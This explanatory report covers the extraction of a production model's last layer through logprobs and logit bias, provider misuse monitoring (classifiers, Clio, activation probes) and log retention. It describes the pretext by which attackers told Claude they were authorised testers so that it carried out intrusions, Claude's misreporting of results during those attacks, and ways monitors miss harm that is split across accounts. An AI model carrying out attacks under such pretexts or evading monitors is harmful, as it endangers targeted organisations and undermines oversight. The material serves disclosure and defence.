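Computers round their numbers, so in practice no list of scores is an exact mixture of the others, and a simple count would never stop rising. Singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids this problem by finding the direction in which the answers vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how much the answers vary along it.

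The toy table has singular values of 15.1, 3.3 and 0. Small rounding errors might change the third to 0.01, which is still tiny next to 3.3. The attacker looks for this drop and counts the values before it.

Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six open-weight models, where they could check the result. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five of the models. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768. They then inspected the model and saw that it used only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision, so 757 was arguably the more useful answer.

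SVD also gives the attacker a version of the last layer,

W̃ = WG,

where G is an unknown invertible matrix with d rows and d columns. The toy table already contains one such version. Columns A and B together equal WG if the columns of G are the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1). SVD does the same job using every answer, so it copes better with errors.

The attacker can't remove G because different last layers can produce identical scores. If one model has last layer W and hidden state h, and another has WG and G⁻¹h, then G and G⁻¹ cancel and the scores are the same. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for the usual designs, an attacker can't determine W exactly, however many requests they send. In principle an attacker could narrow G down to little more than a rotation, but the team had no efficient way to do it.

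### What the researchers recovered, and for how much

No commercial API returned all the scores. OpenAI's API returned logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers ban or encourage particular words by adding a number to the scores of chosen tokens.

An attacker could combine the two features to recover every token's score relative to the most likely token. Adding a large bias moved an unlikely token into the five that the API showed, and the attacker could subtract the bias to find the token's original relative score. Each request revealed four scores, so a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 requests. Finding only the model's width took fewer requests per prompt, because the attacker needed only slightly more scores per prompt than the width.

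The team tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

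OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. To measure accuracy, they used the matrix G that best aligned the recovered layer with the real weights. The typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, a random matrix had an error of about 0.02 in the tests on open-weight models.

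A second team independently found the same weakness and did publish an estimate of GPT-3.5's width. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers would inflate the count. They then inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time, because most known models of that width do. The parameter estimate is much less certain than the width, since it assumes that OpenAI's model has the same proportions as those models.

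### Almost all of the model stayed secret

None of this gave anyone a working copy of GPT-3.5, because the last layer is only a small part of a model. In the largest of Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, which has 65 billion parameters, the last layer contains 32,000 × 8,192 numbers, or about 0.4% of the total. The researchers didn't recover the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden state. Those layers do nearly all the computation, and the last layer can't generate text without them.

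The method probably can't be extended to those layers, which contain many non-linear steps. It relies on the last step being a plain multiplication, and the team's blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that a single non-linear step is enough to break it.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning the last layer, and Finlayson and his co-authors thought knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. A rival could use the width to estimate the model's size, which OpenAI wanted to keep private, and the last layer might make some other attack easier. But a company that wanted GPT-3.5's abilities would have gained much more by spending the same $8,000 on ordinary answers and training its own model on them.

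### How OpenAI and Google changed their APIs

The team had thought of the attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. It notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024.

Both companies limited the use of logit bias and logprobs together. OpenAI's customers noticed almost at once. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user worked out that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported logprobs. An attacker could no longer use it to reveal hidden tokens. OpenAI also increased the number of logprobs it showed from five to 20, according to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. Anthropic did not need to restrict logit bias because it had never offered it.

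A slower attack remained possible wherever customers could still set a bias. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias needed reveals the token's score. The team's best version took 3.7 requests per score, about 15 times the quarter of a request needed before. The number of requests needed is a more serious defence here than it was in 2016. The team estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo-1106's last layer would take up to 400 million requests with logprobs, or four weeks at 10,000 requests a minute. Fifteen times as many requests would take more than a year.

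Finlayson and his co-authors objected that only the first attacker has to pay the full cost. Once someone has mapped the plane on which a model's scores lie and published it, anyone can work out a full list of scores from about d of them, where d is the model's width. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 24 times fewer scores than the full list. The objection is fair as far as the cost of later lists goes, but the published plane doesn't help anyone recover the rest of the model.

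Carlini and colleagues suggested several other defences:

- Replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. Customers could still ban words but not promote them.
- Add random noise to the scores, at the risk of making them less useful.
- Add fake dimensions to the last layer, so that the model looks wider than it is. The team made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.
- Watch for suspicious requests.

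Detecting this kind of attack may be easier than detecting distillation, because few honest customers send the same short prompt thousands of times with a different logit bias each time.

### Signatures and smaller leaks since 2025

An attacker would next try to narrow down the unknown matrix G. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains how to do this and why it is impractical for large models. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, so every hidden state lies on a sphere. The last layer stretches that sphere into an ellipse with d dimensions. The ellipse reveals how W stretches each direction, as well as the model's width, which is all the plane reveals.

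Fitting an ellipse takes about d²/2 lists of scores, where d is the model's width. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the team estimated that collecting them would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. The calculation that follows is a bigger obstacle, because its running time grows with d⁶, so doubling the width makes it 64 times longer. The team completed it for a model with a width of 64 and estimated that it would take thousands of years for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team extrapolated this estimate from small tests and warned readers not to rely on the exact figure, but even a large error would leave the attack impractical with this method.

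The ellipse can serve as a signature because it is so hard to copy. If a customer sues over a harmful answer and the provider denies having produced it, a trusted third party that holds the ellipse could check whether the answer's logprobs lie on it. The plane from the 2024 work can also identify a model, and it was precise enough to distinguish successive versions of one small model during training. The plane could be used to expose a transfer station that swaps models, if the station passes on enough scores. A dishonest operator who had mapped the real model's plane could fake that signature, but not the ellipse.

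Researchers have also found smaller leaks that don't need logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used the logprobs from a single request to work out the number format of a model's scores. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one. In the experiments in *What do your logits know?* (2026), the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, many attributes of the input that the query hadn't asked about. Commercial APIs usually return at most 20 scores, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026).

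### What customers lose when the probabilities disappear

The newest models mostly don't return logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to leave them out whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first, so their customers can't get logprobs. Customers of models such as GPT-6 Luna can get them by switching reasoning off. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether their absence from the Gemini 3 models was a bug, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had returned them, and was told it was intended.

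The models in the 2024 experiments are also being retired. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models, but the original attack no longer works on its API. Nobody appears to have published a way to recover the last layer of a current flagship model.

Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for removing logprobs. The companies may have done so partly for fear of extraction. A more ordinary explanation is that logprobs may be a poorer guide to accuracy when a model reasons before answering. Once the model has reached a conclusion, it may assign nearly all the probability to one wording of the answer, whether or not the conclusion is right.

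Some customers still want logprobs. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer asked OpenAI to bring them back or suggest another way to score confidence. A company that uses a model to sort complaints, for example, might send a complaint to a person if the model gives its chosen category a probability below 90%. Without logprobs, the company can estimate that probability by asking the same question 100 times and counting the answers. For a probability near one half, the estimate is typically off by about five percentage points, and it costs 100 times as much as asking once.

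Customers also lose a way to check on the provider. Finlayson and his co-authors showed in 2024 that changes in the scores can reveal an unannounced update. If the scores change but the plane stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the plane changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. They argued that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers and that the leak is better treated as a feature.

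They are right about the harm from this particular attack, but providers can expose some scores and hide the rest. A customer measuring confidence needs rough probabilities for a few likely tokens, while an attacker needs precise scores for thousands of tokens that the model would almost never write. OpenAI's change in March 2024 separated these needs fairly well, because customers could still read the top of the list but could no longer choose which tokens appeared there. Finlayson and his co-authors knew of no method for recovering full lists of scores from an API without logit bias.

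Hiding the probabilities does little to stop distillation, the more common way to copy a model. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to copy the mathematical ability of a Qwen3 model. The attempts recovered 12% of that ability using only the top scores for each token, 56% using all the scores, and 96% using text that the model had generated. The result covers only one model and one skill, but a provider can't withhold the text from its customers.

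## Detecting misuse in customers' requests

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. It investigated for ten days, closed the accounts involved as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Its targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

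These customers were using Claude to do a job rather than trying to copy it by distillation or extraction, so Anthropic could catch them only by working out what the job was.

### What Anthropic saw

The group had built a program that ran many copies of Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network, testing a password or sorting files. Each job looked like routine security work. The operators also told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to attack computers, but security firms do this kind of work, and Claude acted as if the story were true.

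Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its summary and corrected this the next day.) Claude also read much more than it wrote, which suggested it was going through stolen data rather than explaining things to someone. Neither pattern is strong evidence of misuse by itself, since ordinary coding agents show both.

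Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and exploit it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the plan. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

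The 80% to 90% figure covers running the attacks but not preparing them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the program, which people did. He thought the same attacks would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

### What critics found missing

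The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses it came from, that other organisations can search for in their own records. He also pointed out that the group had used common tools that security products could already detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it.

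Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks the AI had sped up, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the prompts, because other attackers could have copied them. That reason doesn't apply to a count of Claude's failures, which would have helped outsiders judge how much the AI had helped the attackers.

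Outsiders also can't check who was behind the campaign. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would interest China's intelligence service, and operators who kept office hours and took a Chinese holiday off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use an American company's model, where someone was likely to notice, and suspected the group wanted the publicity.

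Anthropic disclosed more in its September 2026 report on misuse. It named a Russian espionage group's malware and included a section of indicators for that group. It also reported that every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now used the method it had described in November 2025.

### Russian and Iranian influence operations

A propagandist may need only a few requests, which may look like ordinary office work, whereas spies and hackers can make thousands in a day. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two such propaganda campaigns. The campaigns used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat app, rather than the API, but API providers face the same problem of telling propagandists from honest customers.

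The Russian campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the campaign's operators ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread so far that officials denied them.

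Most of the time, though, the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These reports described the campaign to OpenAI in the operators' own words. They also revealed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). People writing to their boss tend to exaggerate their successes, so the official denials are better evidence of the campaign's reach. OpenAI gave the campaign a Category 5 impact rating, the first time it had disrupted an operation at that level.

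The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. The earliest appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

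Claude carried out much of the Chinese group's attack, whereas ChatGPT mainly helped the Russian and Iranian operators with their paperwork. OpenAI observed that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI. Banning the accounts therefore disrupted these operators less than it disrupted the hackers. The local researchers and fake journalists could continue their work with a different model or without one.

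### Classifiers, Clio and human review

A provider can't have people read everything, so it starts with automatic classifiers. A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores each request or answer for signs of a particular kind of harm. If the score is high enough, the provider can block the answer at once, record the request or send it for closer inspection. (Providers train separate classifiers to spot bulk copying of a model.)

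A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss a pattern across many. For this Anthropic built Clio, a system that it described in the 2024 paper *Clio*:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary that leaves out names and other private details.
2. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations get similar lists, and sorts them into groups.
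3. A model gives each group a title and a description. The system drops very small groups, which might identify someone.
4. Analysts browse the groups instead of the conversations.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write search-engine spam, although no single conversation looked bad. For such safety work, a few authorised employees can trace a group of conversations back to the accounts involved. Anthropic also compared Clio's results with those of its classifiers and found that the classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests and wrongly flagged fights in Dungeons & Dragons games.

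In a test on thousands of invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That makes it a good tool for finding common kinds of misuse, but it may miss a single careful attacker whose requests don't form a group. The published results on real conversations come from Claude's chat app. An API customer's requests may be harder to interpret because they come from a program that the provider can't see.

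Human investigators then review the accounts that the automatic systems flag, and follow leads of their own. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found through this mix of software and investigators and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to update its classifiers. One investigation can lead a provider to a whole group of accounts. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 such networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

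Analysts can only review requests that the provider has stored. If a customer has a zero data retention arrangement, classifiers can still check each request as it comes in, but analysts have much less to read afterwards.

### Reading the model's internal numbers

Using a second language model to check every step of a long conversation is slow and takes a lot of compute. Reusing calculations that the first model has already made takes less. As a model reads each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to recognize activations that tend to accompany harmful requests.

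In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built the Iris Cyber Probe for Beam, a model made by their employer, Reflection AI. Iris has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's roughly 501 billion. It combines the activations going into one of Beam's layers with a running memory of the conversation, then uses logistic regression to calculate a score for every token, so it can raise an alarm in the middle of an answer.

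To train Iris, the team needed many examples of people misusing an AI agent. Some came from real use and outside suppliers. To create others, the team had an AI play an attacker, trying to get a model to do something harmful and changing tactics when the model refused. Another AI split each recorded conversation, or trace, into chunks covering one request, action or explanation each, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless. The team trained Iris on more than a million of these chunks.

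The team then compared Iris with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text of each chunk and the conversation before it. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless traces in one set of conversations, and tested it on another set:

| Measure | Iris | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
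| Harmful traces detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

Iris has a large lead in locating the harmful part of a conversation, which matters to a provider that wants to interrupt one answer and let the rest of the work continue. Some of that lead comes from flagging more chunks of every kind, but Iris also did better at equal false alarm rates. A provider that only wants to know which conversations to investigate gains little from Iris, because Kimi K3 detected almost as many of the harmful traces. Kimi K3 also raised fewer false alarms in ordinary coding sessions, although there it classified whole sessions, which is easier than monitoring every token.

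These percentages measure agreement with an AI's labels, which may be wrong. The team looked at some of the chunks in harmful traces that Iris had flagged but the AI had labeled harmless, and thought that many of them did contain harm.

With 64 people using the model at once, Beam produced 0.6% less text per second when Iris ran on a separate graphics chip. Because this added one more chip to the four that ran Beam, output per chip fell by about a fifth. When Iris instead shared one of Beam's four chips, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 0.29 to 0.39 seconds. Sharing looks like the better choice, at least for a system of this size.

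The team also replayed successful attacks by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The attacker had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts against Beam, and Iris would have left only 0.56% unflagged. But the attacker had never been run against Iris, and a person who noticed that some requests kept failing would try something else.

Only someone who runs the model can use a probe like this. A customer who uses Claude or GPT through an API doesn't receive the activations and has to work from the text.

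### A million conversations

A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that customers hold a million conversations and that 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that detects 93.1% of harmful conversations and flags 5% of harmless ones will catch

100 × 0.931 ≈ 93

and will also flag

999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995.

Only one flag in 539 is then correct. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about 50,000 innocent customers along with 93 guilty ones.

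The example simplifies the experiment, because the 93.1% refers to chunks and the 5% to whole traces. Using the rates for whole traces makes little difference. The kind of conversation matters much more. Many of the harmless traces in the test were hard cases, and Iris flagged far fewer of the ordinary coding sessions. The provider can also set a stricter threshold and accept that it will miss more. The last two rows of this table combine the detection rate from the test set with the false alarm rate from ordinary coding:

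| Rates | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Correct flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The simple example | 93 | 49,995 | 1 in 539 |
| Whole traces in the test set | 94 | 54,395 | 1 in 580 |
| Ordinary coding, same threshold | 94 | 5,599 | 1 in 61 |
| Ordinary coding, stricter threshold | 80 | 900 | 1 in 12 |

Even in the last row, 11 of every 12 flags are wrong, so a flag can justify a closer look but not a ban. Developers therefore often pair a probe with a slower, more accurate classifier, as Alfano and colleagues note. Suppose that in the simple example a second classifier rechecks the 50,088 flagged conversations, correctly flags 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That leaves 84 harmful and 500 harmless conversations for people to review. At ten minutes each, this would take about 97 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for all 50,088. The provider also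 saves money by running the expensive classifier on only 5% of its traffic.

Two stages work this well only if they make different mistakes. A security firm that tests a client's network with permission sends much the same requests as an attacker, so both classifiers may flag it. Even a human reviewer may have to ask the customer for proof of the client's consent. The Chinese group exploited this similarity by presenting its attacks as permitted testing.

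### Catching harm in time

A monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough, since nobody can take back stolen files. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent helps with a password theft. At message 25, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email. It then collects the passwords that come back and passes the stolen data to the thief at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would come before the agent had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late. The team therefore gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the final act.

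Researchers tested 17 versions of text monitors on about 6,200 simulated conversations. In some of these, the user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The researchers' preferred monitors judged what the agent did rather than what the user wrote. When one of these harmful conversations was paired at random with a harmless one, the preferred monitors gave the harmful one the higher score about 95% of the time. But every monitor did poorly when it also had to raise the alarm at the right time.

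Iris's timing was also imperfect. Of 2,828 harmful traces, it first raised the alarm during the first harmful chunk in 1,586, before it in 279 and after it in 795, and it missed the other 168. The late alarms, 28% of the traces, often still came in time to prevent some of the harm.

Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. In the example above, that would mean about 100,000 false alarms. Their monitors also received every message. If someone spreads a harmful task over many accounts, no single conversation contains all of it, and the provider first has to discover that the accounts are connected.

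### Warnings, bans and appeals

A provider that finds misuse can refuse the request, warn the customer, limit the account or close it. *Safety checks*, a guide that OpenAI wrote in 2025 for customers of its GPT-5 model, describes a gradual approach. If an organisation's requests repeatedly exceeded a risk threshold, OpenAI returned an error and emailed a warning. It usually gave the organisation seven days to fix the problem before cutting off access to the model. A warning suits a business whose user is causing the problem, because the business can remove that user. Warning a spy would be a mistake, because the spy could use the seven days to finish spying.

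Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 on appeal. Its error rate is still very uncertain, because users appealed only about 3.5% of the bans. If everyone wrongly banned appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million. The second figure is almost certainly too high, because an honest customer who needs the account has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer with a thousand accounts has little.

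Neither figure measures how well Anthropic detects serious misuse. A provider can raise its total by closing a million spam accounts and still miss someone using its model for espionage. To estimate how much misuse it misses, a provider could have people check a random sample of unflagged conversations. This works better for common kinds of misuse than for rare ones, because if 100 in a million conversations were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain only one on average.

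A provider can also be right about the harm and still ban the wrong person. Anthropic found that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, had stolen a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. To Anthropic, the attacks appeared to come from the key's owner. The right response is to disable the key and call the owner, who might not otherwise learn of the theft. METR would also have benefited from such a call, although the thief in its case may not have done anything that a misuse classifier would flag.

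### Customers' duties for their own users

When a pupil uses a tutoring app to write threats to a classmate, the AI provider sees a request from its customer, the app's owner. The provider has no contract with the pupil and usually doesn't know the pupil's name, so it makes the customer responsible for dealing with misuse. Since Anthropic can suspend a customer over what an end user did, a business that ignores misuse of its product risks losing access to the model for all its users.

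End-user identifiers allow a narrower response. The app's server adds to each request a string that stands for one pupil and stays the same from day to day. If one string keeps appearing in harmful requests, the provider can block that pupil, or ask the app's owner to do so, without affecting the other pupils. OpenAI calls this field a safety identifier, and Anthropic calls it a user ID. Both companies ask customers not to put names or email addresses in it. OpenAI suggests a hash, a scrambled version of the username or email address that nobody can directly unscramble. A random number is safer, because someone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match.

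The provider has to trust the customer to fill in the field honestly. A pupil can return under a new account unless the app checks who its users are. A reseller that hides its users can enter anything in the field, or give hundreds of people the same string.

Customers also know things that the provider doesn't. An app's owner can see, for example, that a pupil who asks how to write a polite email from a head teacher has just uploaded the school's logo and a list of parents' addresses. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a business should monitor and log its whole product, including the documents it retrieves and the tools it runs, not just the text going to and from the model. It recommends watching for users who repeatedly try to get around refusals, tools with more power than the product needs, and products that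 publish a model's answers without review.

This is a position paper, and it doesn't test how much misuse its proposals would catch. Its full list covers 14 kinds of threat, which is a lot for a two-person company with a tutoring app to handle. Such a company could start with a limit on each pupil's use, an identifier on every request and a button for reporting abuse. A company whose agents can send email or move money has much more reason to keep the detailed logs, since its users can do more harm before the provider notices.

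## The court order to keep OpenAI's logs

Records that a provider keeps to investigate misuse can become evidence in an unrelated lawsuit. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase and answers sent through the API. The New York Times and other publishers requested the order in a copyright case.

### Why the judge wanted deleted chats

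The publishers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission. They also allege that people use ChatGPT to read articles without paying, and they wanted to search users' conversations for evidence of this.

In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of that evidence. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set the deleted chats aside or make them anonymous. By May she still had no clear answer. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

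Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider. She explained her concern by describing a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If such users delete more than others do, the remaining logs will make copying look rarer than it is.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) replied that it still had tens of billions of conversations and that the publishers had no evidence that the deleted ones were different. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

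That inference is reasonable but weak, since people also delete chats about their health, their marriages and their employers. Wang had invited both sides to propose a test of whether the deleted logs differed from the rest. A test on a small sample would have affected far fewer people than an order to keep everything.

### Which customers the order covered

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't apply to ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT Enterprise, and Wang confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise was excluded.

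ZDR customers were unaffected because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers, so it had none to preserve. The order didn't require OpenAI to create records it wouldn't otherwise have made.

OpenAI normally deletes other API customers' requests and answers from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. Keeping them under the order therefore didn't break OpenAI's promise, but it could break promises customers had made to their own users. OpenAI gave the example of legal research services, which rely on its retention rules when they deal with their clients. A tutoring company that had told parents their children's questions would be deleted after 30 days would have had the same problem.

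Willison thought paying API customers might move to providers not under such an order. Moving would have helped for a while, but any provider that keeps logs can receive a similar order when someone sues it.

### When the duty ended

The publishers and OpenAI eventually agreed to end the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites the publishers had listed, many of which have names like those of news sites.

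In October 2025, OpenAI said it still held some data from April to September and that only a small legal and security team could open it. The data probably starts in April because some content from that month was still waiting for deletion when the court issued the order in mid-May.

### The 20 million conversations

The publishers also asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations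 to news outlets* (2026).

The publishers can use a complete sample to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, without relying on OpenAI's search to find every case. But nearly all of the people whose conversations are in it probably had nothing to do with the dispute. A court order limits what the lawyers may do with the logs, and OpenAI removed identifying details, but someone who mentions their job, their town and a rare illness may still be recognisable.

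The sample seems to have come from the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI keeps anyway, rather than from the chats that the preservation order saved from deletion. OpenAI said in October that it wasn't handing over the data it had set aside.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop its models from repeating books and news articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she put off ruling on the plaintiffs' request to penalise OpenAI.

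### Why safety teams want records

Some misuse is visible only across several requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an honest engineer, but together they may point to an attack.

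Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. A classifier that keeps no record of past requests can't count the attempts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a stolen business account is hard to notice without watching for unusual behaviour.

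This matters for ZDR because a thief who uses a ZDR customer's key gets the same privacy protections as the customer. The provider can still notice a jump in billed use, but it may have no stored prompts that show what the thief was doing.

Still, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced their new monitoring systems, neither said how many attacks stored prompts had helped it catch. The examples make it clear enough that some stored context is needed, but customers can't verify how large the benefit is.

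### How long each provider keeps API data

The table shows the usual limits in late 2026. Google sells Gemini both through a developer API and through Google Cloud, with different rules.

| Service | Ordinary requests | Flagged or suspicious use | Who can avoid storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the data to prevent harm | Customers that OpenAI approves for ZDR |
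| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for content and 7 years for classifier scores | Organisations that arrange ZDR with Anthropic's sales team |
| Gemini developer API | 55 days | Possible review by Google staff | Projects that Google approves for ZDR |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | No routine logging for abuse checks | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, by default |

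Anthropic's own pages differ on how long it keeps data from ordinary requests. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete it within 30 days, while the newer *API and data retention* says the company doesn't keep conversations by default, except for its most capable models. A customer without a ZDR agreement should plan for 30 days.

ZDR also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years even under a ZDR agreement. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse for staff to review. Other exceptions depend on which features a developer uses. Anthropic stores batch jobs for 29 days and doesn't block ZDR customers from submitting them, so a developer can give up the protection without noticing. Google stores prompts and answers for 30 days when a Gemini developer uses its search feature, and the developer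 can't turn off this storage.

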